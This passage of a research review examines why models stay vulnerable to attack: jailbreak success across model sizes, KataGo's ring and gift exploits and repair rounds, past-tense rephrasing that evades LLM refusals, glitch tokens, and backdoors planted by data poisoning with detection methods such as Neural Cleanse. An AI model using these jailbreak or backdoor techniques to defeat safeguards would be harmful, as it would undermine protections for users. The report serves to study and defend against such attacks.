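| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 after training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 after training on preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Larger model size gave some protection against GCG and almost none against the other two attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues stress that GCG needed 20 times as much computation to break half of the requests on the largest Qwen model as on the smallest. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, and the computation needed to run a model grows roughly in proportion to its size. Most of the increase is therefore probably due to each step requiring more computation, rather than to the attack needing many more steps.

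Further training also made Tulu 3 easier to attack. Each training stage had a different goal, so the results don't isolate the effect of the number of steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that the final stage rewarded correct answers in a way that weakened refusals.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran a larger and better controlled comparison. They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They then trained each model on 20,000 examples of a simple task with two possible answers, such as recognising spam, and attacked only the examples it got right. Even the smallest model was accurate on most tasks, so low clean accuracy can't explain much of the difference in robustness between sizes.

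The effect of model size depended on the task. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or not, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. In a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Other recent comparisons are just as uneven. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), larger models tended to be more robust, but with only seven models the trend could easily be due to chance. A 7-billion-parameter model failed 62.0% of the time, twice as often as one with 3 billion. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of a model that scores answers and found that inserting misleading sentences worked better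 against the larger ones. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that gradient-based attacks succeeded more often as models grew, the reverse of the Qwen2.5 result. Newer models aren't reliably safer either. Among three Anthropic models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the newest was the easiest to break.

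The strength of the attacker can also create a false trend. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs of models and found that attacks became much less successful once the target was more capable than the attacker. If a tester uses the same attacker against increasingly large targets, the larger ones may look robust only because the attacker is less capable than they are. The tester should therefore repeat the comparison with a stronger attacker.

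Model size helped more when combined with adversarial training. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but used more computation. At every model size they tested, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling its own computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think the defender might eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues.

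## Does training on the failure fix the whole class?

Ordinary self-play didn't stop KataGo from misjudging rings, so its developer began training it on ring positions directly. This kind of repair can also test why a model failed. In a targeted retraining control, the experimenter trains the model on failures an attack found, then checks whether the training also fixes other failures of the same kind.

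### How the control works

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Collect many failures and set some varieties aside. For Go, that could mean training on rings near the corner and keeping rings in the centre for testing.
2. Train one copy of the model on the remaining failures, mixed with ordinary data so that it keeps its general skill. Train another copy for just as long on ordinary data alone.
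3. Test both copies on the known failures and on the varieties set aside.
4. Train a new attacker against the repaired copy and record how much computation it needs.

Comparison with the copy trained on ordinary data shows how much of the improvement comes from extra training of any kind. If the failure came from a gap in training coverage, the model should also improve on the held-out varieties, and a new attack should take far more effort. If the weakness is deeper, attackers should soon find another form of it with little effort. A model that handles the known failures but not the held-out varieties may only have memorised its training examples, in which case training on a more varied sample might still work.

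Tseng and colleagues define the difficulty of attacking a Go program as the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games against it, while using no more computation per move than the program does. Nobody can find that minimum, so each successful attack only sets an upper limit. For a 50% win rate, the computation used to train the program itself is an upper limit known in advance, because a copy of the program would win half the games. They therefore report the adversary's training computation as a percentage of the program's. A figure far below 100% means the adversary found a way to win that takes much less computation to learn than playing Go as well as the program does.

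### Hand-written ring positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. KataGo played both sides and learned from the results. The developer later added positions with other cyclic groups that online players had found, and the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

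This worked against the original adversary. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, the May 2023 network beat that adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search. The adversary's win rate against later networks playing with search fell to 0%.

KataGo also had months of ordinary self-play during this time, and nobody trained a matching copy without the ring positions. But ordinary self-play is an unlikely explanation, because when Tseng and colleagues trained a smaller convolutional network by self-play alone, its vulnerability to the original attack appeared early and showed no sign of declining.

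The repair failed against new adversaries. In their summary, Tseng and colleagues say that further training brought the original adversary's win rate back from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computation that went into the defence. They don't say how much search KataGo used in those games, and their detailed results show lower win rates when KataGo searched deeply. The new attack differed only slightly from the old one. In the version that beat the May 2023 network, the ring had moved from a corner of the board to the middle of one side.

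### The gift attack

To find other kinds of attack, Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. They trained it against the December 2023 network, and it learned what they call the gift attack. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they estimate this network becomes superhuman. The adversary's whole training took 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

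The attack depends on superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. It works as follows:

1. The adversary leaves a group of stones that looks dead inside KataGo's territory.
2. KataGo, for no good reason, plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of KataGo's stones.
3. The adversary captures them.
4. KataGo would now normally capture one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier position, so superko forbids it.
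5. The adversary uses the extra move to make its group safe.

In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, KataGo put its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, which was still harmless. It made the same mistake at moves 344 and 366, which revived two dead groups and lost it the game. A human player would not offer the stones. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids, so it had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

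More search protects KataGo much better from the gift attack than from ring attacks. The gift attack does its damage within a few moves, so a slightly deeper search reveals it. An attacker can set up a ring so that KataGo makes the decisive mistake long before the capture. The gift adversary's win rate dropped sharply once KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, won with the gift attack when KataGo used a single visit but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits.

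### A second repair and a larger ring

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to the training data. When Tseng and colleagues tested the May 2024 network, the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Networks stayed vulnerable to this cyclic adversary until the developer added its positions, which is good evidence that those positions caused the improvement.

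The team trained another adversary against the repaired network. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The table compares it with the cyclic adversaries that beat the two previous networks. The training column shows only the V100 days of computation added to an existing cyclic adversary.

| KataGo network | Added training for the adversary | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with deeper search |
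|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

After ring positions were added to KataGo's training, the May 2024 network trained on 4.7 times as much data as the May 2023 network had. Yet the new adversary won more often than its predecessors and needed the least additional training, equal to 0.7% of the computation used to train KataGo. Including the training the adversary inherited, the total was 9%.

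The adversary with the large ring also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained specifically against that network. The large ring was therefore already a weakness before the February repair, and the earlier search had missed it, so the table doesn't show that the repairs made KataGo easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier adversary happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. The compute an attack takes depends partly on luck, so a single attack that took a lot of compute is weak evidence that a repair has worked.

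The large ring was also easier for a person to copy. Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He had needed more than 20 attempts to win with the previous adversary's ring at 512 visits.

The evidence that training fixed the weakness is stronger for the gift attack, since adding examples brought its win rate to zero. But the team's only new adversary against the May 2024 network started from a cyclic attack, so nobody had searched that network for new versions of the gift attack.

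### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the rings that people have already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried iterated adversarial training, in which a defender and an adversary take turns improving. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary.

In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The team chose this mix because, in preliminary tests, too little self-play often weakened KataGo's ordinary play and too much slowed its progress against the adversary. Once the defender stopped improving, the adversary trained against the new defender.

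Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained on, at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries played badly apart from their one trick. The training also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The final defender lost 66% of its games to the original network when both used 4,096 visits, though it was still clearly superhuman.

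The table shows what each round cost in V100 days, and the most search that the adversary faced while training.

| Round | Defender's training | Adversary's training | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
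| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Over the nine rounds, the adversaries used 18 times as much computation as the defenders. Most of the computation went into finding new attacks rather than learning to resist known ones.

No defender trained against the ninth adversary, which the team used as a test. It won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the original adversary and all nine rounds of its successors took 26% as much computation as training the defender, and the last round alone took less than 4%. The ninth adversary also beat every earlier defender, so they had all been vulnerable to its version of the ring, and eight rounds of repairs had not fixed this.

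This adversary had learned from each defender in turn. To test an attacker without that history, the team took the early adversary that didn't yet build rings and trained it against the final defender alone. It found its own ring attack. The adversary lets KataGo link its stones with "bamboo joints", pairs of stones that normally can't be separated, and then threatens to split one. KataGo protects the joint when it should capture nearby stones, and loses the whole ring on the next move.

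This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's computation. It still won 13% of games with no search at all, so its success didn't depend on searching more than KataGo. At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4%, and the stall-adversary described earlier also won less often. FAR AI concludes that the final defender is easy to attack until it uses a lot of search.

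### Too few examples, or no general idea of a ring

One reading of these results is that KataGo needed more examples, and more varied ones. The hand-written positions were a tiny part of its training. KataGo's training site listed 95 million games and 4.7 billion rows of data by April 2026, or about 50 rows per game. At that rate, KataGo played about 25 million games between the start of ring training and the May 2024 network. If 0.08% to 0.3% of them began from ring positions, that is about 20,000 to 75,000 games. By this rough estimate, those games would have taken 15 to 55 V100 days to produce, far less than the 293 days of added training behind the attacker's large ring.

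The nine rounds partly answer that objection, because 18% of the games were against an adversary and KataGo still lost to new rings. A larger share of ring games was therefore not enough, but KataGo might have needed more variety, since it met only nine adversaries and each mostly repeated one plan. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. They suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks, because generating them was the slow part of their experiment.

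Some evidence suggests that the training carried over to unfamiliar rings. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network won only 5% of games against the final defender, which had never played against it. The defenders' resistance to that adversary improved over the first four rounds and then levelled off. This training also carried over further than training on the hand-written positions did in the opposite test, where the ninth adversary won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

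The other reading is that KataGo learned to recognise particular rings without learning what they have in common. The adversaries varied the ring's size, its position and the shape of the group inside it. These details hardly change the right response, which is to capture the inside group before the adversary captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who could beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. KataGo had tens of thousands of games to learn this from and still failed when the details changed.

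Changing a single stone tests this reading more directly. Tseng and colleagues did this with their vision-transformer program, using a small-board position that Black was winning. The program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning when the stones formed a ring, but only 1.7% after one changed stone broke the ring. The ring therefore caused the mistake, rather than some other oddity of the position. Testing KataGo on many such pairs, built from kinds of ring it had never trained on, would show whether a repair had taught it the general idea.

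If KataGo was gradually learning about rings in general, each new attack should also have taken more computation than the last. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that new attacks took more computation than attacks on an undefended KataGo. Over the nine rounds, the first adversary reached training against KataGo at 1,024 visits within 238 V100 days, while the ninth had reached only 512 visits after 1,005. But from the fourth round, the team also changed a setting that probably made KataGo play better during the adversary's training, and they stopped training early in several rounds. The bamboo-joint adversary is evidence the other way. It was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 V100 days, which is less computation than the original adversary needed to learn to beat the undefended network.

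So a few missing positions can't explain the failure. KataGo seems to learn much less from each example of a ring than a person would. The new attacks took little compute to find, which fits that explanation better than a simple gap in the data. But the experiments don't show that training on more varied attacks would fail. A network that generalises poorly might still learn the underlying idea from hundreds of different attacks. A fairer test would train several copies on increasing numbers of attacks, then use the same amount of compute to search for new attacks against each copy.

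### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. A larger network series appeared in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues didn't attack because their modified software couldn't run it without extra work. In March and April 2026, the project added two strong networks trained with help from the company ZhiziGo. By September 2026, KataGo was training new transformer models. No one appears to have published a retest of any of these networks with a freshly trained adversary. The cyclic attack beat Tseng and colleagues' own transformer program, so the switch to transformers alone is no reason to think the weakness has gone.

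The most recent evidence is an anecdote. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to play like a fool. He described messy, senseless-looking play that slowly wears the program down and can win even after giving it nine extra stones. This resembles Pelrine's use of the cyclic attack. But the report names no current program or settings and includes no game records, so it can't show whether KataGo's later training has helped.

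### The same test on other models

A weakness also moved after a repair in a different kind of network. Quantum computers make frequent errors, and a program called a decoder uses repeated measurements to work out which errors have occurred. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adversarial training of a neural-network decoder cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, while accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. A newly trained attacker then succeeded mainly at a different point in the input, and successes at the old weak point fell from 36,610 to 1,339.

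With chatbots, the known failure may be a way of phrasing a harmful request that refusal training didn't cover. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) studied models that refused a request in the present tense but often answered it when it was rephrased in the past tense. The experimenters trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 reworded requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations.

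When refusals made up only 2% of the training examples, the success rate of such requests still fell to 24%, with up to 20 attempts at each. The model wrongly refused 6% of harmless requests, and a larger share of refusals in the training data raised that rate. The result suggests that missing examples caused much of the failure. But the experiment tested the same kind of rewording that the model had trained on, and searching for other phrasings would be a harder test.

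The gap persists in newer models. *PAST2HARM* (2026) found that a related attack still works on models that handle both text and images, and attributed this to refusal training with too little grammatical variety.

OpenAI has tried training against an attacker that keeps changing. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on a fixed set of attacks quickly overfit to them. They instead train an automated attacker and several defending models together, across many kinds of task. The attacker is rewarded for causing a valid failure, and a defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. In KataGo's nine rounds, by contrast, each defender trained against one frozen adversary at a time.

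The defenders became more robust to attacks they had not trained on, and Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6, which was trained using the attacker, is OpenAI's most robust model yet against prompt injection. But OpenAI had used weaker versions of the attacker to train every main model since GPT-5.2, and the stronger attacker still broke all of them up to GPT-5.5. Those models had learned to resist many known attacks, but a better search found more, as it did with KataGo. Testing GPT-5.6 the same way would require training a new attacker against the finished model, with at least as much computation as the attacker used in its training.

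## Was anything like the failing input in the training data?

Retraining a large model to test for a coverage gap takes a lot of computation, and usually only the developer can do it. Testers can sometimes search the training data directly for inputs like the ones that failed. If the data are secret or too large to search, the model may still carry signs of what it was trained on.

### Why KataGo learned so little about rings

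David Wu, KataGo's developer, estimates that fewer than 0.1% of natural games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. Top professionals produce a notable case only every few years.

In a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu explains how such rarity could leave the network with a faulty rule. A group that touches many empty points is hard to capture, so the network has to count them. Wu thinks it learned something like following the group in every direction and adding up the empty points until each path ends. On a ring the path never ends, so the network would count the same points repeatedly and overrate the group's safety. The rule works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, and even a ring often survives by chance, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder rule.

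Wu tested whether the ring caused the error by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. Breaking the ring removed the error, even when the group inside was still surrounded. This supports the explanation that KataGo learned a faulty rule, but it doesn't show that it learned the rule because rings were rare. There is better evidence for rarity from a later change to training, when KataGo began starting a small share of its games from ring positions. Its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months, and Wu infers that rings had been much rarer in its games before the change.

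KataGo may have trained on tens of thousands of games containing rings, even if such games were rare. The 2022 network had trained on about 2.9 billion rows of data, or some 58 million games at 50 rows per game, and 0.1% of those would be 58,000 games. But rings differ in size, in the number of empty points each group has left, in whether the group inside is alive, and in many other ways. Ten features with only two values each would make 1,024 kinds of ring, with fewer than 60 games per kind on average and almost none for some kinds.

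Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, and self-play explores them reasonably well, but Wu argues that what the network learns from them doesn't carry over to rings. In a later Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo*, he says that people can often grasp the idea from a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of nearly every variation. His explanation is therefore partly about missing data and partly about poor generalisation, and someone who regards the weakness as separate from undertraining could accept the second part. Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly but still fails on some configurations, which is consistent with the mixed results of adversarial training.

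### Changing the superko rule

A tester can also check whether a model has learned something by changing one input that should change its answer. Wu did this with positions from the gift attack, which exploits the superko rule against repeating a position. The rule decides who wins the fight in these positions, so changing the superko setting in the network's input should have changed its predictions. It didn't, and Wu concluded that the network had not learned that the rule mattered there.

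Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralised. The superko setting almost never affects the right move. Shapes like the one in the gift attack turn up fairly often in real games, but usually after a different order of moves, so superko doesn't apply and the gift is harmless. A search of the training games for similar-looking positions would probably have found plenty, making coverage look good, but the games lacked the combination of that shape with the order of moves that makes superko apply.

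This kind of probe needs no access to the training data, but it does need a comparison with positions where the network responds correctly to the same setting. Without one, the tester can't rule out that the network ignores the setting everywhere. A prediction that fails to change shows only that the network hasn't learned something, since it could have trained on many relevant examples and still missed the pattern.

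### Confident forecasts in lost games

KataGo's forecasts are another clue. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 99% chance happen about 99% of the time. KataGo was badly calibrated against the pass-adversary, because it forecast a near-certain win in games that it nearly always lost.

Wang and colleagues also measured the error in KataGo's forecasts during games against the cyclic adversary, using the negative logarithm of the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. This error is 0.69 when the forecast is even and 5.3 when a player is 99.5% sure of winning and loses. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's error stayed well above its usual level in self-play for most of the game and came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves from the end.

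Wang and colleagues point out that neural networks can clearly predict the results of the pass-adversary's games. The adversary's own network, which had trained on these games, predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%. On the adversary's second-to-last move, the network's predicted score was typically off by about 2 points, compared with 223 for KataGo.

That comparison makes it unlikely that this kind of network can't represent the answer, and it is consistent with a gap in the training data. The bad forecasts on their own are weaker evidence of a gap, because an adversary trained to win will steer towards positions that KataGo wrongly rates as safe. KataGo would therefore look badly calibrated in these games whatever the cause of its mistakes. A fairer test would measure its calibration on ring positions chosen without regard to whether KataGo misjudges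 them.

### Tokens that a language model has hardly seen

The question has a clearer answer for language models, because a tester with access to the training text can count how often each token occurs. When the text is secret, the tester can use Land and Bartolo's detector for undertrained tokens like "SolidGoldMagikarp". The detector relies on the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.

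Most models have one table of embeddings for reading tokens and another for predicting them. If a token never appears in training, its row in the input table gets no useful updates. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the row slightly at every step:

new length = old length × (1 − ηλ)

Here η is the training step size and λ is the decay strength. After enough steps, an unseen token's embedding is close to zero, so an unusually short input embedding may mean the token was not in the training data.

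Some models use a single table for both purposes, and the warning sign is then different. At every step the model has to give some probability to every token in the vocabulary, so training keeps pushing down the ones that never occur, and pushes them all in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and measure how far each token's embedding E points away from it:

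distance = 1 − (E · u) / (|E| |u|)

A small distance marks a suspect. The detector then runs its repetition test on the most suspicious 2% of tokens.

They could check these indicators against real token counts for OLMo because its training data is public. The indicators tracked token frequency across ten orders of magnitude. When they prompted the model with all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 that the indicators ranked most suspicious. Those 993 tokens failed over 500 times as often as the rest. The table gives results for some other models.

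| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Jamba | 65,536 | 1,280 | 6 |

Two Gemma models had vocabularies of the same size, but the smaller model failed on four times as many tokens, so the vocabulary alone doesn't determine how many tokens fail. Land and Bartolo used the public data from which the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a code model, was built to trace several of its undertrained tokens for Swiss German dialects to a single file of solutions to a word game. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of StarCoder2's undertrained tokens were variable names or parts of them.

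### What researchers have found since

Undertrained tokens are still common. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 291 collections of published model files. In 67 of them (23%), ordinary text could produce a token whose input embedding had shrunk to nearly zero. All 67 were among the 190 models with separate input and output embedding tables.

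In one of these models, OLMoE, all 251 near-zero tokens were missing from a sample of 364 million training tokens. The sample was only about 1/14,000 of the total, so a token could be missing from it and still have occurred thousands of times in training. The lengths of the embeddings are stronger evidence that the tokens never appeared. Under OLMoE's published training settings, the embedding of a token that never appeared would shrink to about e⁻²⁶ of its initial length, or a few parts in a trillion, and 250 of the 251 embeddings had almost exactly the expected length.

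These tokens can disrupt training even without an attacker. In some newer designs that replace part of the usual attention mechanism, a near-zero token can make the gradients so large that the software discards the training update. When Liu and colleagues continued training one such model on Telugu text, this happened on about 20% of steps.

Embedding lengths are less reliable for estimating how often a model has seen a token. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) could check their method against the 13 of 256 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8 text. In all four models they examined, exactly those 13 had embeddings that looked untrained. For the remaining non-English bytes, the frequency they inferred for Qwen3.8-27B was within a factor of four of an estimate from public text. But above a certain frequency, which differs between models, a longer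 embedding doesn't mean a more frequent token. They recommend the method only for order-of-magnitude estimates, calibrated separately for each model.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses embeddings from OpenAI's open-weight model to draw conclusions about what GPT-5, which uses the same tokenizer, was trained on. A commenter raises a similar objection, that many factors affect an embedding's length, and asks for experiments that separate them.

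Testing a model on the same text split into different tokens gives better evidence of cause. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. On average, the models failed at least one task for 14.88% of tokens. This is far above Land and Bartolo's usual 0.1% to 1%, mainly because the definition is much broader and can include words a model knows well but whose letters it miscounts.

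Replacing each failing token with other tokens that together spell the same text eliminated 85% of the failures, with no change to the model's parameters. So for most of these tokens, the problem was how the model represented the text, not the text itself. But the 85% comes from searching for the best replacement for each token. A fixed rule that split each token into the two pieces it was built from repaired only 38% to 44% on three models. Even those repairs don't prove undertraining, because shorter pieces also make spelling and counting easier.

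Strange output is weak evidence that a token is rare. The prompt in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* is just "see the below" followed by a dash. Tang and colleagues cite the post as a sign that glitch tokens persist in Claude Opus 5, but its author thinks the model was continuing what looked like an unfinished message. That explanation seems more likely, since the words are all common.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

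For whole sentences, testers can search the training data for matching passages. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose 4.6 trillion training tokens are public. It sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow, so it can find a phrase without reading everything. For each model answer, it finds the longest passages that also appear word for word in the data, keeps those made of the least common tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each passage. This takes 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens.

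An expert rated the relevance of documents returned by an earlier version of the tool on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The tool's developers warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer.

The tool also misses sources that differ slightly in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top of the list was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of the paper's own tool. A tester who finds no exact match therefore can't conclude that the model never saw anything similar.

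Other tools search for text with a similar meaning, but they also make errors. *DataDignity* (2026) tests whether such tools can find the document that supplied a particular fact, including when the prompt uses role-play or obscure wording, as many jailbreaks do. The paper's trained scoring model raised the rate at which the true source appeared in the top ten results from 37.3% to 52.2%, so it still missed the source in nearly half of cases. According to the paper, a document can closely resemble an answer without having supplied the crucial fact.

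Influence methods try to measure cause more directly, usually by using gradients to estimate how the model's output would change if a given example had been left out of training. They are too slow to run over trillions of tokens. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) compared methods on three tasks, such as finding the source of a fact. No method was best on all three, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the conclusion they want. Testers should therefore choose the method before seeing its results, and preferably use two that work differently.

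### Rare inputs and similar inputs

An input's rarity in the training data shows only that undertraining is possible. Of the 993 most suspicious tokens in OLMo, 818 passed Land and Bartolo's test, although a probability of 1% was enough to pass. A tester who looks only at failures would miss these tokens. It is better to compare failure rates on rare and common inputs that are otherwise alike, without using an attack to select either group.

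Nor does plenty of data guarantee that a model has learned it. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, took strings of text that were definitely in the training data of the Pythia models and counted which token came next each time:

predicted share = (times the string was followed by that token) / (times the string occurred)

The model's probabilities matched these shares almost perfectly for 20% of the strings but were far off for many others. Some of the differences are harmless, since a string that occurred once has only one recorded continuation and a good model should allow for others. But the models also did poorly on some frequent strings that many different tokens can follow, which a shortage of examples doesn't explain.

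In Go, it is hard even to decide what to count. If positions are similar when most of their stones are in the same places, a ring and the same ring with one stone missing are almost identical, yet a single stone can reverse a program's forecast, as it did in Tseng and colleagues' test. Counting positions that contain a large ring is more useful, but nobody would have thought to do that before the attack revealed that rings mattered. The gift attack requires a still finer measure that includes the order of moves. A tester should therefore report the measure of similarity along with the count, and check that inputs that are similar by that measure tend to succeed or fail together.

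## Was the fault planted during training?

A gap in the training data is usually an accident, but someone can create a fault on purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of a model's training examples or adds new ones. Often the attacker wants to create a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, and then fail in the way the attacker chose. An attacker with access to the finished model can also create a backdoor by editing its parameters.

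*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples. An adversarial change is usually made for one image and works on an untampered model, whereas a single backdoor trigger works on almost any image given to the tampered model. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. In four image classifiers that the team poisoned, the trigger worked at least 97% of the time, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.6 percentage points.

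A backdoor can easily look like an adversarial vulnerability that persists despite good training. Training for longer on the same data won't remove it, because the poisoned examples are still there, and adding clean data may not help much either.

### How an accident can produce the same model

Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs, and several hundred of the dog photographs it trains on have a small red square in one corner. Adding a red square to a picture of a cat may then change the model's answer to "dog". An attacker may have added the squares to the training photographs, or the photographs may have come from a kennel that stamps its logo on every picture. The image files are the same either way, so training produces the same model, and no test of the model can show who added the squares.

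Real classifiers learn such shortcuts without tampering. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) shows that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and cites earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen et al., 2021) reports a small patch that made a clean, publicly available model misclassify 78% of its hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch resembled a junco's eye and beak.

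An attacker can exploit an accidental shortcut too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical model that labels buildings in aerial photographs and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch at its base so that the model would label the base a school.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who receives a finished model often can't see its training data. Neural Cleanse therefore searches the model itself for a trigger. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model put nearly every image in that class. If m says how strongly the patch covers each pixel (from 0 to 1) and Δ gives the patch's colours, the altered image is

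x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The search minimises the model's loss for the chosen class plus a penalty on the total of m, which keeps the patch small. A planted trigger is a shortcut into one class from all the others, so that class should need an unusually small patch. To decide what counts as unusual, the method computes an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |patch size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. If the median size is 70, the MAD is 7, and one class needs a patch of 14, that class's index is 56 / 10.4, or 5.4. The method flags any class that needs a small patch and has an index above 2.

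The team tested six infected models and a clean version of each. The index was above 3 for every infected model and below 2 for every clean one. But in an infected face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that nobody had tampered with. The reconstructed patch can also differ from the attacker's trigger. In two models it was in a different place and only about a tenth and a sixth of the trigger's size, so looking at the patch may not settle whether someone planted it.

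The method also misses some backdoors. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that a search for a fixed pattern fails when the trigger is a style change across the whole image.

False alarms became a serious problem when researchers tried such methods on hundreds of models. In TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, teams had to pick out the infected models from large mixed collections. The models in the second round classified artificial traffic signs, and Neural Cleanse flagged 332 of 552 clean models. Some signs were nearly identical, such as two classes in one clean model that were both blue octagons and differed only in a small central symbol. A patch resembling that symbol, as small as a planted trigger, made the model classify one sign as the other.

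### Comparing the patch with natural differences

If a patch works only because it looks like part of the target class, it should rely on the same internal features that normally separate the two classes. EX-RAY tests this in three steps:

1. Find the smallest set of internal units that distinguishes the two classes. Swapping the activations of these units between an octagon of one class and an octagon of the other should swap the model's answers.
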